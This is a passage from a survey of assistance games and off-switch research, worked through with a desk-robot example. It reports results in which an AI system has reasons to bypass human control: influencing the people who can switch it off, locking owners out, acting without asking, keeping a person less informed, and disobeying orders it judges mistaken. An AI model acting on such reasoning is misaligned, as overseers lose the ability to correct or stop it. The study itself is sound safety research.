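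The largest loss from making an agent indifferent is its incentive to learn. *Learning values versus indifference* compares an indifferent agent with one that is uncertain about its values in the ordinary way. The uncertain agent has an incentive to learn more and to protect its ability to learn, but it may also have an incentive to push the answer in one direction. The indifferent agent has neither incentive. At p = 0.5, a truthful answer from the owner is worth 5 to the ordinary desk robot, so it accepts the penalty of 1 for asking. If the robot instead receives compensation that holds its expected score constant whenever its belief changes, the answer is worth 0 and it never asks.

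The essay considers a compromise that compensates the robot so that it has no preference between the two possible answers but still benefits from getting one. Its author reports being unable to make this work, and the desk example illustrates one possible reason. If the robot knows what the owner wants, it can earn 10 when the owner wants the papers discarded and 0 when the owner wants them kept, so the compromise adds 10 to every reward in the "keep" case. The robot now has a reason to ask and no reason to prefer either answer. But if the owner's answer still settles the matter, an honest question and a leading one both score 9, so the robot has no reason to choose the honest one.

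## Assistance games, 2016–2026

So far the desk robot's owner has behaved the same way whether or not a robot was watching. Suppose the owner wants to keep the papers but is holding a dirty coffee cup, and the pile is the nearest place to put it. An owner who ignores the robot puts the cup on the pile. The robot takes this as a sign that the papers are unwanted, so p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, as before, and the robot shreds them, a loss of 20. An owner who knows how the robot reasons will carry the cup to a shelf instead, even if the walk is a loss of 1.

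The robot's likelihood model is now out of date. Owners who think ahead like this never put a cup on papers they want, so a cup on the pile is stronger evidence that the papers are unwanted than the robot assumes. If the robot allows for that, the owner has to reconsider where to put cups. Each one's best policy depends on the other's, so one has to solve for both together. Hidden-goal MDPs can't do this, but an assistance game can because it makes the person a second player.

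### The CIRL game

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has the states and discount factor of an MDP, separate action sets for the human and the robot, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) that depend on both players' actions. It also has a set Θ of reward parameters, a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and a distribution P₀(s, θ) over the initial state and reward parameters.

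The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, determined by θ.

The robot's objective in this game is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. A robot that instead copied its owner's preferences might watch its owner drink coffee for a few mornings and end up wanting coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't need to add an extra reward for teaching or learning.

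Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not account for teaching, since it assumes that the person is an expert acting alone. For example, making one cup of coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee, because a good teacher would also point out where the spare beans are.

In general, a game between partners with private information is far harder to solve than a POMDP, because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. CIRL avoids this difficulty because θ is the only private information and never changes. The game can therefore be modeled as if a coordinator, who sees everything the robot sees, directed both players. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that covers every θ, such as "put the cup on the pile if you want the papers discarded, and on the shelf if you want them kept".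 The human applies the rule to the true θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the human's action.

The coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so it has |S| · |Θ| hidden states. The desk has two physical states and two values of θ, so it has four hidden states. The coordinator has seen exactly what the robot has seen, so they have the same belief about θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the state and that belief. The robot also knows the human's rule, because the rule is part of the solution, and uses it as the likelihood model, whereas Fern and colleagues' assistant had to estimate a person's habits.

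The solution assumes that the two players could agree on everything before the human learned θ. Real pairs can't always do so, and several agreements may be equally good. For example, a cup on the pile of papers could mean "discard" and a cup on the shelf "keep", or the other way round. Either convention works if both players use it, but if they use different ones, the robot could discard papers the human wants to keep. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to later work.

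### Giving up reward to teach

The example of paperclips (worth θ each) and staples (worth 1 − θ each) shows what an optimal teacher does. In the earlier version, the person followed a fixed rule. Here, the person chooses which two items to make, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person who considers only their own two items makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is worth 1 whatever θ is, so they have no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this behaviour responds to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each.

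A person who knows how the robot will respond compares the totals:

- Two staples, then 90 from the robot: 92(1 − θ)
- One of each, then 50 of each from the robot: 1 + 50 = 51
- Two paperclips, then 90 from the robot: 92θ

Making one of each is best when its total value, 51, is at least as large as both other totals, which is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, for instance, the person's own items are worth 1 instead of the 1.02 that two staples would be worth, but the value of the robot's output rises from 45.9 to 50.

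The robot's responses are still best once it knows that the person is teaching, so the two policies form an equilibrium. This equilibrium is also close to what the pair could do if the robot knew θ. The robot would then switch from making 90 staples to making 50 of each item at θ = 4/9, or about 0.444. The person switches at a very slightly higher θ because the signal itself also has a small effect on the reward.

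Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers that if a robot assumes people demonstrate tasks as experts would, people who understand the robot have a reason to demonstrate them differently.

They tested the idea in a simulation in which a person steers a robot around a grid for half the run, and the robot then starts from a random square and works alone. The reward was a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to a known point on the map. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. The teaching demonstrator chose a path τ to maximise

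(reward along τ) − η × (distance between the features of τ and those the true θ would lead the robot to expect)²

where η sets how much reward to give up for a clearer lesson. On one map, this path visited both of the rewarding areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both demonstrators on 500 random reward parameters, with 3 features and with 10. In both cases the robot lost less reward, compared with a robot that knew θ, after watching the teacher.

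The robot in this experiment used a standard program that assumes a roughly expert demonstrator rather than a deliberate teacher, so people could benefit from teaching existing systems. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, and few real users would. The robot did best when its program assumed that the demonstrator was somewhat unreliable. It learned nothing if the program assumed random behaviour. If the program assumed perfect behaviour, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the teacher's demonstrations could not distinguish between them.

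### Planning for two players

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but many actions. A rule for the human assigns an action to every θ, so there are |A^H|^|Θ| possible rules, and the coordinator has |A^H|^|Θ| · |A^R| combinations of rule and robot action to consider at each step. In a kitchen with three ingredients, where each player can add a unit of one of them or do nothing, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations with two possible recipes and about four million with ten.

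Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the exponential term. A complete plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to anything the human does. The human knows θ, so given such a plan, they can work out the value of each of their own actions and take the best one. The planner can do the same calculation for each θ separately and never has to search through the rules. The value of a robot plan that starts with action a^R is then

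α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ max over a^H of Σ T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) α′(s′, θ)

where α′ is the value of the rest of the robot's plan after it sees a^H. Only the robot's four actions are left to search over in the kitchen, however many recipes there are. The answer is still exactly optimal.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved even the six-recipe version in about 0.3 seconds. Extra ingredients make the problem harder, because they add actions for the robot too. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, and the standard method hadn't finished after two hours.

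The same update can handle people who make mistakes. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. A common model is the Boltzmann-rational human, whose probability of taking an action increases exponentially with the action's value.

In some solutions, the person subtly teaches the robot what they want. Suppose a sandwich needs one meat and two breads, and a soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. A person who wants soup adds tomatoes, because the sandwich has none. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because adding bread would suit either recipe. Waiting would be wasteful for someone cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that the person wants a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

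In tests with three ingredients, pairs who communicated like this always made the right meal. When the simulated person cooked as if alone and the robot interpreted their actions that way, the pair failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues also tested mismatched robots and people. Pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time if the person taught, even when the person made random mistakes. If the person didn't teach, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time with a perfectly rational person and about 40% with an erratic one. A small pilot study suggested that real people teach robots this way, though Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

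### A game with 10^400 goals

Exact planning is possible only when the goals are much simpler than what people ask of an assistant. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a much larger game, a simplified version of Minecraft in which players build with blocks. The person has a particular house in mind, and the assistant has to help build it. The grid has 1,100 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air, and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

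Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human, which turns the game back into a POMDP for the assistant. They then trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error, but it built almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the human's plan gets most blocks wrong at first, so it soon learns to leave blocks alone. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then have an incentive to stop the human from building and do the work itself.

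AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. A network takes the history of the game and produces four outputs: a suggested action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the human's next action, and a probability for each type of block at each location. The block probabilities are the assistant's belief about θ. They are stored as 1,100 small distributions, one per location, because it would be impossible to list all 10^400 houses. The search uses the network's predictions to simulate the results of different actions. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices, and to predict what the human actually did and which house they wanted.

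With the first human model, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO, and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. AssistanceZero did as well when it used the trained network without search, so its advantage came from its training rather than from extra computation during play.

The choice of human model mattered too. Simulated people who maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated recordings of five people were too slow, at about 9%. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 26%. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with it and compared the result with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. They also tested both with real people, who rated each helper from 1 to 5:

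| Helper | Actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by the helper | Rating from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Its handling of corrections impressed them most. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced blocks, because it treats a correction as evidence about the plan. The imitation-trained assistant had only about nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, which makes AssistanceZero's advantage over it less impressive. The study did not include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because people would struggle to judge single moves in a building game.

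AssistanceZero solves only for the assistant's policy. Its human model had learned some habits from people playing with a helper, but it didn't choose actions based on the assistant's belief, as the person in the paperclip example did. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models. The actions are messages, θ is a written description of a task, one model simulates the user, and another judges whether the task was completed. An assistant trained this way would benefit from asking clarifying questions.

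### Learning a convention by playing

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) returned to the coordination problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, with players who meet many times. In each round, the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both get the reward. The players start without an agreed convention and must learn one as they play.

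Finding the best convention is hard even for a single planner who controls both players. A convention can be seen as a menu of pairs, each made up of a human action and the assistant's response. The human looks at θ and picks the best pair on the menu. Adding a pair to a menu helps no more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu, because the longer menu is more likely to contain a good option already. This property, called submodularity, allows fast algorithms to guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in these games unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

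Two separate learners can reach the same 63% benchmark. The human plans for both players but changes policy rarely, and the assistant adapts quickly to the human's current behavior. Over T rounds, their total shortfall against the benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players start with a shared code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, which is about as slow as possible.

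The result is less useful for the desk robot than it sounds, because it requires both the human and the assistant to follow the algorithm, and it assumes the assistant sees the reward after every round. The desk robot never sees the reward. The result also allows preferences to change between rounds, but not in response to the assistant's actions.

### Keeping options open

Sometimes the robot can learn θ only by waiting for the human to reveal it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) studied this case in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* and called it a delayed specification game. The human announces the full reward function at a random time, and the robot learns nothing about it before then. The paper compares the robot to a restaurant that has no customers yet and should prepare for a range of orders.

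They prove that the value of what the robot does while waiting has two parts. One is the reward it collects before the announcement, scored by the average reward function R̄. The other is its ability to do well afterwards: the best value it could achieve under each possible reward function from wherever it then is, averaged over those functions. If the announcement has the same chance q of arriving at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP with the reward

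R′(s) = (1 − q) R̄(s) + q E[V_R(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − q)γ. Here V_R(s) is the best value the robot could achieve from s if it knew that R was correct. The robot doesn't need to track a belief, because its belief stays the same until the moment it becomes certain.

In the desk example, suppose p = 0.7 and γ = 0.9. Shredding now is worth 1. If the papers are intact when the owner speaks, the robot's expected further reward is 7; if they are shredded, it is 0. If the owner speaks with probability q at each step, the value W of waiting satisfies W = 0.9 × [7q + (1 − q)W], which gives W = 6.3q / (0.1 + 0.9q). Waiting is therefore better than shredding now whenever q is above about 0.02. As q approaches zero, the robot goes back to maximising the average reward.

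Turner and colleagues use the result to explain a method for limiting side effects. The method penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals, which discourages actions such as pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out. The optimal reward in their game has a similar form.

But a robot can keep its options open in ways that people won't like. A robot that has charged its battery and collected all the keys is ready for any instruction but also harder to stop. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent may prevent people from correcting it, or go where they can't easily reach it. Neither behavior would help the robot in their game, because its actions don't affect when the announcement comes. In practice, owners may find it harder to give instructions to a robot that has locked them out.

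### An inference ceiling

A robot designed to learn a person's preferences can still be unable to infer them from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and they have stacked two. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one more on top and one at the side. The person places one block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

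Suppose the robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. Someone who wants the squat shape will always place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape needs both blocks and doesn't mind which comes first, so they place one at the side half the time. If the robot starts with probability b on the squat shape and sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

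This is the highest the robot's belief can go after one action, however rational it thinks the person is. If b is below 1/3, this maximum is below 1/2, so the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely.

When b = 0.2, a person who wants the squat shape can't get it with either move. If they place a block at the side, the robot's belief that they want the squat shape rises only to 1/3, so it puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If they place a block on top, the robot becomes certain they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side.

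Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible, at least in the short term. The word has a narrower meaning here than in the shutdown literature, because the robot is trying to help rather than resisting anyone, but no action available to the person would show it that it isn't helping.

The remedy is for the robot to interpret the person's action as teaching. It imagines a person who expects to work with the naive robot above, and who thinks that robot slightly random, so that it usually but not always takes the action it rates higher. With b = 0.2 and a moderate amount of randomness, the naive robot places its block at the side 34% of the time after seeing one at the side. After seeing a block on top, it places another on top only 12% of the time. The person's expected rewards are then:

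| The person wants | Place a block at the side | Place a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent and prefers to start with the block on top, because a block at the side makes the naive robot a little more likely to go wrong. Each shape therefore has its own best action, and a robot that follows this reasoning can treat a block at the side as proof that the person wants the squat shape. Its belief that they want the squat shape goes to 1 from any starting value above zero, and it places the last block correctly.

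This works in one step for what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, the reasoning above gives each goal a separate set of best actions, and when the person uses these as signals, the pair earns as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the resulting policies are optimal for the whole game, however long it lasts. Their algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable and finds the signals, in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The paperclip game isn't action-separable, because a person at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send the signal.

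The test in the paper is a calculation with the block game, not an experiment with people. Across a range of starting beliefs b, the naive robot's belief levelled off at 2b / (1 + b) as the person was assumed to be more rational, while the belief of the robot that expected teaching approached 1. However, as the imagined naive robot becomes less random, the difference between the person's options shrinks exponentially, so the person has to be extremely rational to act on it.

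It also matters whether the person is teaching. Someone who wants the tall shape and pays no attention to the robot will start at the side half the time, and a robot that expects teaching will then build the squat shape. With b = 0.2 and a person like this, that robot gets the shape wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the naive robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot that expects teaching still gives people more control, because they have some way to get either shape.

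### Making goals easier to see

A robot can also learn more from one human action by arranging for different goals to require different actions. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for "critical decision points", states in which people with different goals would do different things next. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing a batter, so a robot learns little from watching someone mix. If the robot does the mixing, the person's next step may reveal which one they are making.

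The robot scores each state by how much the predicted actions differ between goals. It then plans a few steps ahead, weighing this information against progress on the task. In a cooking task with up to 30 meals, it identified the goal earlier and more accurately than robots that only watched, and than a robot that maximised information but gave too little weight to the meal. It also caught people sooner in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person has an incentive not to teach it. The method needs a list of possible goals in advance and assumes that the person's goal doesn't change partway through.

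A robot that is unsure of a person's goal must decide how much to help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision in devices that blend a person's control signals with their own, such as a robotic arm for someone with limited movement. It shows that, under some smoothness conditions, the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The system it describes chooses how much to help using its whole belief about the goal, not just its best guess. In very ambiguous situations, this system finished tasks 23% faster than systems that inferred the goal first and then chose how much to help.

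The system also adjusts how it forms beliefs based on how well the task goes. This is probably harmless when the goal is a pill bottle and the training reward is right. But its beliefs no longer come from Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood model, so the guarantees that depend on that rule don't apply.

### Do language models keep track of what a user wants?

A chatbot that helps the same user over many turns is in the same position as the robot in an assistance game, but its designers haven't given it an explicit belief about the user's preferences or a rule for updating that belief. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models behave as if they had both.

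In one test, an assistant recommends flights to a user over five rounds. In each round, it sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which the user prefers. The user has a fixed weight for each feature and always picks the flight with the highest score, so an ideal assistant can start with a belief about the weights and update it by Bayes' rule after each round. Qiu (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that language models without special training performed much worse than this ideal. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, they often relied on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

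Qiu addressed this by training a model to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, including the early ones that turn out to be wrong. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues compared this method with training on the user's true choices, mainly using Gemma 2, a small open model from 2024. The model trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. Before either kind of training, the model did little better than the one in three expected from guessing. The first model's lead on this measure isn't surprising, because it was trained to agree with the ideal assistant.

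Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the ideal assistant's belief about the user from the models' internal activity. The classifiers worked in the middle layers of both trained models, and worked better in the one that had copied the ideal assistant. When the researchers altered the activity to insert a different belief, the copying model's recommendations shifted partway to match. The model trained on true choices contained more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. So a language model can acquire something like the augmented state, but it won't necessarily act on it.

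Flight choices are an easy case, with five rounds and a user who never makes mistakes. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models on evidence that arrived over many turns. Larger models were better at identifying the type of user, but in a task about biased coins they could become more confident than the evidence justified. The models also favoured the user's side more when they took part in a conversation than when they only read the same evidence, whereas an ideal Bayesian would reach the same conclusion either way.

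Language models also have trouble updating their beliefs over long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how closely models' updates about an opponent matched Bayes' rule. In simple games, the match was fairly good at first, but by the tenth round it had fallen by more than half for beliefs decoded from inside the models. *BED-LLM* (2025) found that models that were simply given the earlier questions and answers often formed beliefs that contradicted those answers.

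One response is to keep the belief outside the model. *HabitusMem* (2026) is a memory system that records claims about the user, each with its evidence and the situations it applies to, and passes on only those relevant to the current request. It doesn't calculate probabilities, which would be impractical for years of conversation. Newer claims can replace older ones as preferences change. If a user tells the assistant to stop using a fact about them, the system marks the claim as withdrawn rather than false, a distinction that a probability distribution over θ cannot record.

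## Uncertainty as a reason to accept shutdown, 2016 onwards

In an assistance game, the robot has a reason to learn what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2016 that it also has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Someone who reaches for the switch has probably noticed something wrong with what the robot is about to do, which is useful information for a robot that is trying to help but isn't sure how. Their proof covers one robot, one person and one decision, and most later work drops one of the proof's assumptions.

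### The off-switch game

The robot has an action in mind, and U is the value of that action to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, for instance by disabling the switch and going ahead. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

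A perfectly rational human allows the action whenever U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so proposing it is worth max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0. Averaging over the robot's belief gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options, so deferring is never worse than either. The difference between the two sides is

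Δ = min( P(U > 0) E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) E[−U | U < 0] )

The first term is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting alone. Deferring is strictly better when both terms are positive, that is, when the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. If it is sure the action can't do harm, deferring and acting are equally good.

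For the desk robot, deferring is worth 10p and shredding at once is worth 30p − 20. At p = 0.7, deferring is worth 7 and shredding is worth 1. At p = 0.99, the values are 9.9 and 9.7, so even a very confident robot waits. The gain from waiting is again the value of information, which here comes from the owner's decision about the switch.

The robot gains from waiting only if the human's decision depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a person at the switch with lightning, which might also turn the robot off. If the robot expects to be allowed to act with a fixed probability q, whatever U is, waiting is worth q × E[U]. That lies between 0, the value of switching itself off, and E[U], the value of acting immediately, so waiting is never better than the better of those two options. They also contrast their finding that an uncertain robot with a rational owner prefers to keep the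 switch working with the work of Soares and colleagues, whose methods could at best make a robot indifferent to its off switch.

The proof also assumes that there is no penalty for consulting the human. With the earlier penalty of 1 for interrupting the owner, the desk robot shreds without asking if it is confident enough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep supervising a robot not to penalise it for contacting them.

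Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that human control is a drawback for a robot with no doubts about its goal or competence, even when the goal is human welfare. Such a robot may have a reason to influence the few people who can switch it off, since any harm to them is a small part of everyone's welfare, though it has no reason to wipe people out. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent uncertain about its objective, under the conditions of the off-switch game.

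### Owners who make mistakes

Suppose the desk robot's owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. Deferring is then worth 10p(1 − ε) − 20(1 − p)ε. Subtracting the value of shredding at once shows that deferring is better when

20(1 − p)(1 − ε) > 10pε

The left-hand side is what the owner saves by correctly stopping the robot, and the right-hand side is what the owner loses by wrongly stopping it. When the robot would otherwise leave the papers alone, the comparison is with 0 instead. The highest error rate at which the robot still defers depends on its belief:

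| Belief p | Highest error rate | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | Leaves the papers |
| 0.7 | 46% | Shreds them |
| 0.95 | 9.5% | Shreds them |
| 0.99 | 2% | Shreds them |

Deference weakens as the robot grows more confident. If the human's error rate is above zero, the robot stops deferring once it is confident enough.

The inequality holds exactly when a "no" from the owner would make the expected value of shredding negative. By Bayes' rule, a "no" changes the odds in favour of "discard" to pε against (1 − p)(1 − ε). A confident robot therefore defers only if a "no" would change its mind. At p = 0.99 with a 5% error rate, a "no" lowers p only to 0.84. Shredding would still be worth about 5, so the robot doesn't give the owner the chance to stop it.

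An agent is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

They also analyse a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and suppose the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

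Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action. The first term is what the robot gains because people tend to stop bad actions. The second is what it would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. More uncertainty about U gives the first term more weight.

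Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated what would happen if a designer made a robot treat its evidence about what a customer wants as less reliable than it was. The robot had a stronger incentive to wait, but it was less useful to the customer. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian belief. The excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because a robot that is too unsure can't pick a good action to propose.

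"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges a further limit of its model, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

### Obedience against value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three of its four authors with the off-switch game paper, examines how obedient a robot should be when people are imperfect. The robot receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it. The paper compares a blindly obedient robot with one that infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and acts on those preferences.

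Suppose the desk robot has ten piles of old newsletters to deal with, and the owner wants either all of them discarded or all of them kept. Each order is right 80% of the time. The robot starts at p = 0.5, and the owner says "shred" nine times and then "keep" for the last pile. Each "shred" multiplies the odds in favour of discarding by 4 and the "keep" divides them by 4, so the odds end at 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. An obedient robot leaves the last pile on the desk, while a robot that infers the owner's preferences shreds it, which almost certainly leaves the owner better off.

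Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, where each choice is independent of the one before. The best possible robot acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences, and at every step it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. After enough orders, it learns the person's preferences and follows an order only when it is the best choice available. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but takes longer to appear because unreliable orders are weaker evidence of the person's preferences.

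A robot can do better than its owner's orders only if it sometimes disobeys them. Hadfield-Menell (2021) repeats this point in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* and also claims that uncertainty gives a robot an incentive to seek supervision. The two claims are compatible, but in this model the robot becomes less obedient as it learns.

The theorem assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues doubt that it ever will be, and recommend methods that err on the side of obedience. In one such method, the robot ignores its starting belief and acts on the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. If the strength of those preferences is suitably limited, the robot follows the first order it receives whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. The theoretically optimal robot might disobey that order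 if its starting belief strongly favors a different action. Misjudging how error-prone the person is can also change the optimal robot's actions, but not the simpler robot's.

If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot is less obedient than it should be, and may do worse than one that simply follows orders. Milli and colleagues therefore tested a trial period in which the robot obeys ten orders and checks whether they fit its model. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when the model was incomplete and did no harm when it wasn't.

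### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version, the human and the assistant want the same result, but each sees only part of the situation. Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers.

In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

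| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person has to answer without knowing which code it is. On version 1.0, saying yes has an average payoff of −1, so the person says no. On version 2.0, the average payoff is +2, so the person says yes. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

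The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The four results are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, and their average of 1.75 is the best the pair can achieve. An assistant that cares only about the person's payoff will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational, because always asking would let someone on version 1.0 veto code that would have worked.

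Garber and colleagues prove that at one extreme, where the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, as in the original game. At the other extreme, the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows and never needs to defer, because it can work out what the person would decide.

The assistant can defer less when the person knows more. In a variant of the example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. The only disastrous combination is type B on version 1.0, which loses 5. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, and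 knows to refuse on 1.0 and accept on 1.1. The pair avoids the disaster and runs the code in every other case, for an average of 4/3. Always asking would average only 7/6, because the person could no longer infer the type of code from being asked.

Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. Communication helps if the assistant can describe everything it has seen, since the person can then make every decision. In the file example, an assistant that could say which code it had would always ask, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

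These effects occur even when the person ignores what the assistant's decision to ask might reveal. In that case, giving the person more information can lower the payoff, which gives the assistant a reason to keep the person less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses people only when this is best for them can still be a concern. The payoffs in a model may not capture everything a person cares about, so a designer may want to give up some payoff for more deference. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. Their model has one round and assumes free feedback and a rational human, so the failures come only from knowledge being divided between the human and the assistant.

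### Doubts about the decision theory

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions three assumptions behind the original proof: that the robot has perfect access to the person's preferences when it defers, that it maximises expected utility, and that it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

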